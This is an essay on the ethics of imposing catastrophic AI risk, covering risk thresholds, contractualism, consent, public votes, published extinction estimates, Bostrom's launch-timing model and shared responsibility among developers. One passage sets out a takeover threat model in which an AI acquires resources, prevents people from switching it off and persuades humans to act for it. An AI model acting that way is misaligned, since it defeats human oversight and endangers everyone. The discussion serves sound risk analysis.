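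It is also hard to explain why some acts seem worse than others that carry the same risk. A Sunday drive for pleasure might give someone who lives near the road a one-in-a-million chance of dying. So would a game of Russian roulette played on that person with one bullet and a million chambers. Most people would forbid the game even if it gave as much pleasure as the drive. McCarthy suggests that the player *intends* the risk while the driver merely foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man who plays the game only because somebody has offered him toast for doing so. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but what he does is hardly any better than if he did.

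A threshold has an even worse problem when a risk is spread over many people. In an example Smith takes from McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical into a pond, giving one neighbor a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or into a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold falls between those two figures, only dumping it into the pond violates a right, even though dumping it into the river has nearly a two-in-three chance of harming someone. A developer could likewise avoid violating anyone's rights by spreading a danger thinly over the whole world.

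Smith's solution is to stop measuring risk only by probability. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts for which harm would be a normal outcome, meaning one that needs no special explanation. A death in Russian roulette needs none, however many chambers the gun has, but if a toaster kills the neighbor, people will look for a wiring fault or a gas leak. This also resolves the river case. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to come to harm, at least one person there faces a high risk in this sense, and if they are all in the same position, they all do.

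How his test applies to AI depends on the developer. A company with several independent safeguards might argue that a disaster would require all of them to fail, just as a toaster fire requires a series of faults. A company that can't explain why its model behaves as it does, and whose executives have predicted a catastrophe, would have trouble calling one abnormal. The test may be too strict about pure chance, though. It treats a vaccine that kills one patient in ten million at random like the roulette game with more chambers, but vaccinating people without their consent is less clearly wrong than playing the roulette game with them.

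### Fair systems and safe options

Other philosophers have focused more on what people exposed to a risk get in return. Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to impose "normal" risks of death on each other, since each gains the same freedom. Nozick objected that a child who dies from such a risk has had no comparable benefit.

Sven Ove Hansson set a stricter condition in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because pedestrians depend on buses, ambulances and deliveries, and the traffic laws apply to everybody. Frontier training looks much less equitable, because the residents of Lisbon impose no comparable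 danger on the developer and have no part in making the rules.

It is hard to decide how large the "system" in Hansson's test is. If it covers modern technology as a whole, almost any risk will pass, because nearly everyone is better off than people were in 1800. If it covers only frontier training, the test might also have stopped early aviation, when few people flew but anyone could be hit by a falling plane. Hansson's idea works best when the same people repeatedly face the same kinds of risk, so it is least suited to a single gamble with everything at stake.

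In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the American legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people takes something from them even if no harm follows, because it reduces their autonomy by removing safe options from their lives. If one of two paths through a wood has a hidden trap, a walker who happens to take the other comes home unhurt, but she had only one safe path when she should have had two. Thomson had good reason to resist treating a risk as an injury, and Oberdiek's account explains the wrong without doing so.

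But making toast also makes other people slightly less safe, so, as Smith observes, the autonomy view doesn't by itself solve the puzzles about small risks. A critic can add that the walker never knew about the trap and would have made the same choice without it. Still, the view captures something important about catastrophic AI risk. Nobody can move away from a model that might kill everyone, whereas people can often avoid a dangerous road and can sometimes move away from a dangerous factory.

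### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. They compare one person's complaint with another's and don't add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. They disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will get hurt. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand, so a one-in-a-million risk of death gives someone only a very weak complaint. Ex post contractualists look at how people fare in the possible outcomes, so if somebody is sure to die, that person's complaint counts in full even before anyone knows who it is.

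Frick (2015) defended the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. In his Mass Vaccination case, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralyzed limb. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of none. Frick would choose the second, since it gives every child better prospects. The ex post approach would reject it, because about 1,000 children would die who could have lived with a paralyzed limb, and their complaints are stronger than anyone else's.

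The ex ante approach gives too much weight to what people happen to know. If doctors could identify the 1,000 children in advance, those children would have full-strength complaints, and Frick's verdict would reverse without any change in who lives or dies. Rüger argued in 2018 that Frick's case for giving identified people priority is unsound, and that contractualists should adopt an amended ex post view. The ex ante approach would also allow an AI developer to keep everyone's complaint weak by never investigating whom its model was likely to hurt.

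*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* tries to repair the ex ante view by discounting complaints according to the *objective* risk, not the risk as people see it. If a hidden gene already determines which children will die, those children's complaints aren't discounted, whether or not anyone has tested for the gene. But the objective risk that the 1945 atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere was presumably zero, so on this view the bomb's builders put nobody at risk of that catastrophe, although they couldn't rule it out. And if a model's design and training data already determine whether it will turn against people, the objective risk may be close to zero or close to one, and nobody knows which.

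Ex post contractualists face the problem of paralysis again. Over enough years, air travel is almost certain to kill somebody on the ground. That person's complaint about dying seems stronger than any traveler's complaint about having to take the train, so ex post contractualism would prohibit air travel unless contractualists amend it.

### Separate risks and a shared risk

The earlier comparison between pollution and a training run is a good test of these theories. If 8 billion people each face a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300 of them will die. If they share a single one-in-a-million chance of dying together, almost certainly nobody will die. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). The theories differ on whether anything else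 matters.

| Approach | Can it tell the two apart? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among people now alive | No | There are 8,000 in both cases |
| A right against high risk, or McCarthy's right against all risk | No | Each person faces the same harm at the same odds |
| Smith's normalcy test | No | It depends on how the danger arises, not on how many die together |
| Rothbard's direct threat | No | It asks only how near and definite the threat is |
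| Ex ante contractualism | No | Each person's prospects are the same |
| Ex post contractualism | Yes | Somebody's death is almost certain with separate risks and very unlikely with the shared one |
| Oberdiek's autonomy | Partly | With separate deaths, other people can raise a victim's children or finish her work |
| Hansson's fair system | Yes | Only the shared risk could destroy the system itself |
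| Nozick's compensation | Yes | Only separate deaths leave anyone to pay or to receive payment |

Ex post contractualism treats separate risks and a shared risk differently. With separate risks, someone is almost certain to die, so that person's complaint counts almost in full. With the shared risk, the same complaint has only a one-in-a-million chance of arising, so it is about a million times weaker. Contractualists don't add complaints together, so it gets no stronger when 8 billion people would share it. The theory therefore treats a gamble with human extinction as easier to justify than the scattered deaths. A defender could say that the gamble at least leaves people equal, since either everyone lives or everyone dies. Most people will probably see the theory's conclusion as a reason to think that individual complaints are not all that matters.

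The two cases also differ in expected lives lost if we count people who would otherwise live in the future. Losing 8,000 people would barely change the size of later generations, while extinction would prevent all of them. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10 billion lives.

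Häggström is wary of relying on such sums. With Bostrom's largest estimates, even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of extinction comes to trillions of expected deaths, so the same reasoning would rule out crossing a street, which is the problem of paralysis again. He thinks the figure of 8,000 should carry very serious weight, but he doesn't think even that settles the matter alone, since decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

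But his doubts are about tiny probabilities, and he puts the current risk from AI at tens of percent. Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver has a one-in-six chance of killing its victim. If the danger from a model were anywhere near that, the puzzles about toast and country drives would not help its developer's case. The risk would be far above any plausible threshold for a right against high risk, and each person would also have a strong complaint on the ex ante approach. Only Rothbard's rule might still forbid interfering with the developer.

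### When nobody is left to compensate

If separate risks killed 8,000 people, a developer could in principle pay $10 million for each death. The total, $80 billion, is less than the maximum Anthropic could spend under its two agreements with SpaceX. It would be hard to work out which deaths the model had caused, and the money wouldn't bring anyone back, but families could receive some compensation.

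Nozick suggested that potential victims could benefit while still alive by selling the right to any payment for their death to a company that buys many such rights. A one-in-a-million chance of $10 million is worth up to $10. But the right is worth nothing if the risk is that everyone dies together, because no buyer would survive to collect, and there would be no developer to pay or court to enforce the claim.

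Even a developer with unlimited money therefore cannot follow Nozick's policy of paying those who get hurt. His other two policies remain, which are prohibiting the act and paying everyone who faces the risk beforehand. A developer that promises to take full responsibility if its model goes wrong could compensate people for a data leak or a crashed power grid, but not for the outcome they fear most.

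Extinction risks also count against the view that only actual harm can wrong anyone. If someone gambled on extinction and lost, no one would be left to judge them, so courts could only ever hear cases in which extinction did not happen. A court that looked only for actual harm would clear the gambler every time, whether the odds of extinction had been one in a million or one in two.

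## Could consent, a vote or a share in the benefits make a catastrophic risk acceptable?

A court can judge a gamble with extinction only if humanity survives it, so permission would have to come first. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, opens his 2025 paper with an example of someone asking for permission. You are in a taxi with the two people closest to you when the bridge ahead begins to rise for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

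You would say no. Häggström thinks Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had even more reason for restraint when deciding whether to release the GPT-5 model. The driver knows the odds, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The driver risks four lives, while Altman might be risking eight billion. And the driver at least asks. (OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on the paper.)

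The comparison assumes that AI could kill everyone. Häggström argues that people can build a machine far better than any human at the skills useful for taking over the world, because evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible thinker and thinking doesn't seem to need a biological brain. He expects this fairly soon, though he says the timing is open to reasonable debate. Unless developers manage to give such a machine goals that fit human ones, it may pursue others, and almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off. It wouldn't need robots if it could persuade or hire humans to act for it.

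Even if all that is true, the taxi jump is an unusually bad bet. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose about 146 days on average, or 1% of that time, to gain five minutes. Developers claim to offer much more than that. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, jumping might be sensible, but the driver should still ask the others. The story is therefore better evidence that the driver should ask than of what the answer should be when the benefits are large.

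### Asking eight billion people

In medicine, informed consent means that patients understand what a doctor proposes and may refuse it. If a developer needed this kind of consent from everyone its model might kill, each of them would have a veto. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals. The same rule would have stopped railways, power grids and most other large projects. But Sven Ove Hansson's *Informed Consent out of Context* (2006) argues that anything less than a veto shouldn't count as informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström).

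Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere. It raises the same problem for researchers, because nobody can opt out of the climate. Under the Oxford Principles, which a group of British academics proposed in 2009, researchers should consult the people their work affects and "ideally" get their prior informed consent. In 2021, Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in northern Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people there, objected. The flight would only have tested equipment, without releasing any particles. A small group had in effect vetoed a test with almost no physical risk, while AI developers have not asked any such group before training models that their own staff fear.

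Perhaps consent doesn't have to be explicit. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong also considered implicit consent, which people give by their conduct, and hypothetical consent, which they would give if asked. A developer could claim implicit consent from the many people who use its products. But someone who uses a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has hardly agreed to the training of a far more powerful successor, and other people don't use chatbots at all. David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man who had been carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. People who refuse to use AI would still be exposed to the risk.

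Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, doubted that developers need permission at all. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, he pointed out that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power or cars, and asked what right anyone now has to take generative AI away. This is a good reply to people who object only that AI will change their lives, but not to people who fear extinction. Carmakers did not predict that cars might kill everyone, and each generation could pass new traffic laws after seeing what went wrong.

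### What a vote would have to settle

Häggström accepts that individual consent is unworkable here, but thinks developers need the agreement of the population as a whole. He thinks this could come from elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the subject, but he wrote in 2025 that neither condition was met. Democracies routinely authorize smaller risks. When a legislature permits a nuclear power station, opponents also live with the danger, and most of them accept the decision as legitimate.

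A vote on catastrophic risk would need a more specific question than "Should AI development continue?", because voters would have to know how large a risk they were accepting, from which models, and in return for what. They would also need the people who know most to be candid. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words to sound sensible in the press (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). If he is right, voters who relied on public statements would be agreeing to a smaller risk than insiders believe exists.

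Majorities shouldn't normally be able to endanger a minority for their own benefit. A risk of extinction differs from most such cases because those who vote for it also bear it, which gives them a reason to be careful. But some people have more to lose than others. A child has perhaps 70 years to lose and no vote, while an 80-year-old with cancer has far fewer years to lose and might gain many. A later election also can't reverse an extinction, and many constitutions require more than a bare majority even for changes that are much easier to undo.

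A developer could answer that elected legislators have heard the warnings and chosen not to ban the work, which is a democratic decision. This argument has some merit, especially where legislators have debated the danger and passed milder rules. But legislatures often fail to act because they are busy or evenly divided, and none has voted to accept a stated chance of human extinction.

Opinion polls suggest that the public would be reluctant to consent. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of more than 2,300 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% said they would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would outlaw the development of AI "smarter than humans". That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, surveyed 2,000 American adults. In that survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is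 proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% favored fast development with little regulation.

These results show that people are worried, but not how much risk they would accept. Neither question included a probability or the possible downsides of delay. Almost anyone will agree that a product should be proven safe if they aren't told that proof might take 30 years, or that a cure for Alzheimer's might have to wait. A more useful poll would offer the same people several combinations of risk, benefit and delay. Still, a developer that claims the public has agreed to its project has very little evidence for it.

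Even a perfect American referendum would leave out about 96% of humanity. People in other countries could get a say through a treaty, and governments have sometimes reached worldwide agreement. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the protocol reduces a danger, while a treaty accepting a chance of extinction would require every government to let someone else impose one. A dictator's signature is also weak evidence of what the country's people would accept. Requiring every state to agree would give each of about 200 governments a veto, just as requiring every person's consent would give one to each of 8 billion people.

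Nobody can ask future generations for their consent. Häggström has some sympathy with counting their lives, but considers it an "impractical detour" when AI might kill people who are already alive. Future generations still matter to the question of consent, because adults today might have the authority to risk their own lives, but it is much less clear that they may risk their grandchildren's chance to live.

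### How large a risk?

Voters would need some idea of the probability of catastrophe, and published estimates vary enormously. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts on catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Developers' own staff have also given estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in a 2023 interview and at an Axios event in 2025. Maxwell quotes the estimate that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave in reply to Coxon's resignation post.

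METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a different kind of judgment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered only the danger that models existing in July 2026 would pursue goals their developer didn't intend.

| Who | When | What might happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
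| Experts on AI risk | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Amodei | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | 10–25% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's July 2026 models causes a catastrophe | Low |

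Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different risks. Amodei's figures cover more than extinction, so a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever would presumably count as things going really badly. Hubinger also considers the risk from existing models low, so his figure doesn't contradict METR's judgment. He fears later systems that improve themselves, and he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

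A risk that is low today may soon rise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

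The superforecasters' figure is the most reassuring in the table, and they have the best general forecasting record. But they greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Their median forecast was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in 2025. That error is a reason to give their low extinction figure less weight, though it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

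### Do the numbers mean anything?

Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that such estimates are irresponsible because a percentage from a company's head of alignment sounds like an expert measurement when it is only a personal hunch. Epidemiologists estimating the danger of COVID could draw on earlier outbreaks and tested biological mechanisms. Nobody has seen an AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold also notes that Hubinger finished college in 2019, but this is a weaker point because very few people have worked on the problem for much longer.

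The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more systematic case in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases and no accepted theory, so they rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable citizens reject.

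The researchers' survey gives the sceptics some support. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI, the median estimate was 10% rather than 5%. This narrower question should have produced the lower estimate, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so these answers are poor measurements of the risk.

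But poorly supported estimates don't show that the risk is small. Gold agrees that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them, and objects only to the percentages. If nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, nobody can say it is below one in a thousand either. Häggström concludes that developers should have to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small, because they want to impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about freedom also applies to developers. A developer that goes ahead is acting on the belief that the danger is acceptable, which reasonable people reject, and the people it endangers can't opt out.

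Hubinger's figure is relevant even if it is a bad estimate. Suppose a man believes that one of the ten chambers in his revolver is loaded, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. He acts wrongly even if the gun is empty and he had no good evidence for "one in ten". A developer whose senior staff believe their work has a 10% chance of ending in extinction can't defend itself by saying that they are probably bad at estimating.

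The burden of proof can also be too heavy. Aaronson argues that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s kept demanding more safety until it was too expensive to compete, and that the world burned more coal and gas as a result. No developer could meet the burden if it meant ruling out every conceivable disaster. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by setting a target. An airliner's manufacturer has to show that a catastrophic failure of its systems is extremely improbable, in practice about one in a billion for each hour of flight. It can do so because engineers know how often the parts fail. AI developers are building systems they don't yet understand well enough to make such estimates, so for now they might be unable to show that they had met even a reasonable target.

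### Spending a Faust parameter

Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, if those questions have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

Häggström treats this as a limit on the risk from continued AI development as a whole, and warns against applying it to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. If each of *n* independent releases carries a risk *p* of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises with each release.

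| Releases | Total risk at 2% each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

After 35 releases, a catastrophe would be more likely than not. To keep the total risk across all 35 to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

Real releases aren't independent. If the danger depends mostly on a single unknown fact, such as whether today's training methods tend to produce models that turn on people, then surviving ten releases is good evidence that the eleventh will be safe too, and the total stays closer to 2%. The risk could also grow as models get more capable. Suppose it starts at 0.01% and doubles with every release. The first few risks would look negligible, and a developer that checked only whether each model was slightly more dangerous than the last would see nothing alarming. Yet the total would pass 2% at the eighth release, which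 alone would carry a risk of 1.28%.

Aaronson's definition weighs the risk against getting the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. No single model release delivers that, so the definition gives a reason against accepting a 2% risk of catastrophe for each model.

Aaronson's parameter is only the risk he would accept, and he didn't claim that it binds anyone else. Someone who cares less about quantum gravity might accept a one-in-a-million risk, or none.

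### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Developers promise other benefits besides knowledge. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine improves dramatically. Superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse aging.

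His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and if everyone's death rate stayed that low, people would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

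That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, and if it added one year, 2.4%. By the same arithmetic, a 10% risk would be worth taking only if success added at least about four and a half years. People who expect AI to bring better drugs but no cure for aging could therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and still refuse a risk as large as Hubinger's.

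Developers could also delay the launch rather than give it up entirely. Bostrom supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people continue to die of other causes. In this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that would take a little over nine years. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of the people who could have benefited would die in the meantime.

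In this model, a planner who cared only about the lifespans of people now alive would launch even with an almost one-in-five chance of killing them all. Bostrom adds refinements such as caution about large gambles and a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. In many versions, the best course is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He says that none of this implies a particular policy, and he lists ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret military programs.

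The model leaves out future generations, as Bostrom acknowledges. It counts extinction only as the earlier deaths of 8 billion people who would have died anyway. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting, but that people also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch. That may be a fair answer about timing, but it doesn't address the wish for the world to go on, which a launch could defeat completely and a delay would not.

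### Placing a bet for someone else

If Bostrom is right that some launch would be a good bet for nearly everyone now alive, the developer could claim hypothetical consent, on the grounds that people would agree if they understood the odds. Ex ante contractualists, who judge an act by each person's prospects, would find this attractive. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. He might have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. It doesn't follow that a court could force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday, after he has learned what it is worth. Hypothetical consent can be evidence that an offer is fair, but it doesn't give anyone the power to accept the offer on other people's behalf.

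The surgery analogy leads to the same conclusion. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without her consent commits an assault, as the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in a 1914 case, and it is no defense that the operation helped her. The law makes an exception in emergencies, when the patient is unconscious and can't wait, unless the surgeon has reason to think she would refuse. A developer might claim this exception because nobody can get an answer from 8 billion people while 170,000 of them die each day. But the polls give developers some reason to think people would refuse. Governments can also hold votes, and two years for a vote is slow only by the AI industry's standards, so humanity isn't like a patient who is unconscious and can't wait.

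The people who decide to take the risk may also want different things from the people they endanger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. The likely reason is that a selfish person may die of old age while waiting, whereas humanity as a whole would survive that death. A developer's executives also stand to gain money and fame from being first.

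Sharing the benefits would remove part of this objection. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is an average, so some people may get nothing. If a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, someone who would get the new medicine goes from 40 expected years of life to 1,260. Someone too poor to get it goes from 40 to 36, and bears the risk only for other people's benefit. A developer that relies on the argument from benefits should therefore guarantee access to the medicine beforehand. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar proposal for profits, in which AI companies would commit in advance to giving away a share of any extraordinarily large earnings.

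A share of the profits alone could not compensate people for a large risk. If a life is worth $10 million, compensation for a 1% risk of death would be $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for everyone, which is several times the world's annual economic output. Better health and longer life might be worth that much to people, but those who would still rather not take the risk have no way to decline it.

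People who are dying have the strongest objection to requiring consent. If the public votes to wait, a woman with a year to live loses her only chance of a cure, and she didn't consent to that either. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor would generally do better from an earlier launch, so a ban that comfortable people find prudent may harm them most. Their interests deserve great weight in any vote. But a patient who needs a new drug has no right to have it tested in a way that might kill the whole town, even if she will certainly die without it. She can ask the town to take the risk, and the town might be right to agree, but neither she nor the company that makes the drug can agree on its behalf.

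## Who is responsible when many developers add to the same risk?

Unlike a drug company that endangers a town by itself, an AI developer can usually blame others too, because several developers are building similar models at once, often on other companies' machines.

Responsibility can be hard to assign when many contributors add to a danger, since each seems to make little difference. The same can happen along a supply chain. If an investment firm owns a chip, a cloud provider rents it out, a developer trains a model on it and a user asks the model for malware, each can say someone else made the harmful choice. Harm can also build up in steps so small that nobody can tell which one went too far.

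Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the sudden, decisive event described in most writing about AI and extinction with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms build up until they cross a critical threshold. People usually treat these smaller harms as matters of ethics or social policy. Suppose one company's models make convincing fake news easy to produce, another's help criminals break into banks, and a third's put millions of people out of work. A society might survive any one of these but be too weakened by all three to cope with a war. A regulator who examined each product separately would find nothing catastrophic to prohibit.

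### Does one contributor make a difference?

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, invented the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the first version, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns that victim's dial a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In the second version, each torturer presses a button once, which turns the dial one step for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought these "Harmless Torturers" still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people.

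Parfit also imagined a Single Torturer. A thousand people are each about to suffer, from natural causes, as much pain as 999 of the tiny shocks would cause, and one man adds one more shock. According to *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021), Parfit indicated in the first printing of his book that this man also acts wrongly. If so, the wrong can't depend on belonging to a guilty group, because the man acts alone.

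Shrader-Frechette (1987) discusses Parfit's argument that an effect can matter even if nobody can feel it. In his example, a thousand wounded men share a hundred pints of water, and 900 people could each add one more pint. Each added pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint. Suppose a man says after every contribution that his thirst is at least as bad as before. If he is right each time, his thirst must be at least as bad after the last contribution as after the first, although his share has grown from about a tenth of a pint to a whole one. That is absurd, so some of the contributions must have helped him, whether or not he noticed.

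Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines thousands of factories with chimneys so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of poison from any one factory. Many people fall ill, but each owner can apparently say that the poison from his factory harmed nobody. Kagan rejects dividing the blame equally among the owners as a solution, because a member's share of what a group did isn't the same as the difference that member made.

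Kagan argues that the difference one person makes is real but hard to see. Suppose a shop orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. Each customer has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011), a blog post on Kagan's paper, gives the general rule that a 1/*N* chance of causing *N* units of harm is an expected harm of one unit.

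Critics doubt that a person's expected effect always equals their share of the total harm. A shop that throws away unsold chickens may not notice one sale, and the customer's chance of triggering an order could be far below 1 in 25. Galvin and Harris (2014) argue that individuals can't make a difference to climate change and that Kagan's appeal to expected effects doesn't solve this problem. Walsh accepts that one person can make a contribution that isn't superfluous, but places the duty to reduce the harm on the collective, not on each member.

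These objections are good when the contribution is driving one car journey or buying one chicken. They may also apply to a person who uses a chatbot a few times a week. They are weak when applied to frontier developers, because there are very few such developers and each adds a great deal to the risk.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers each add an independent 2% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one stops and nobody takes its place, the total falls to 7.8%. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that drop of about 1.8 percentage points would save, in expectation, roughly 148 million people now alive.

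As with a series of releases, these risks may not be independent. If the only danger is a flaw in a training method that all five developers share, the total risk is 2%, and one developer leaving would not reduce it. Each of the five could then truthfully say that its own participation makes no difference. Parfit's example of the torturers is a better guide here than calculating each company's separate effect.

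A similar problem arises when every company is reckless. If each of the five carried an independent 50% risk, the total would be 96.9%, and it would fall only to 93.8% if one company left. Each company would be 25 times as dangerous as in the original example, but its departure would lower the total by less than twice as many percentage points. If we blamed companies only for the difference they make, each company's recklessness would reduce the blame on the others.

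### "If we stop, someone less careful will do it"

Developers more often argue that a rival would take their place. The table starts with five developers who each add a 2% risk, then shows cases in which one of them acts differently.

| What the developer does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Leaves, and nobody replaces it | 7.8% |
| Leaves, and an equally careful rival replaces it | 9.6% |
| Leaves, and a rival twice as dangerous replaces it | 11.5% |
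| Stays, and halves its own risk to 1% | 8.7% |

Leaving makes things worse on average only if the chance of being replaced, multiplied by the replacement's risk, exceeds the developer's own risk. If the replacement would be twice as dangerous, the chance of being replaced has to be above one half. The developer therefore has to show both that a replacement is likely and that it would be worse.

If a leading developer such as Anthropic left, others would quite likely replace it in some respects. SpaceX has told regulators that it could easily find other uses for the capacity Anthropic rents, and Anthropic's engineers and customers could go to competitors. But rivals also depend on the leading developer's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to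 learn from and worse algorithms to steal. By the same reasoning, a leading developer's departure would slow its followers somewhat.

If a developer is right about its rivals, leaving would do no good, but it may still wrong people by staying. A burglar can't defend himself by proving that another burglar would have robbed the same house. The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job researching chemical weapons, and if he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Williams thought that George's own part in the work matters as well as the outcome. Most people will find this at least somewhat persuasive, but it is less so when the outcome is extinction. If taking the job would halve the chance of everyone dying, George should probably take it.

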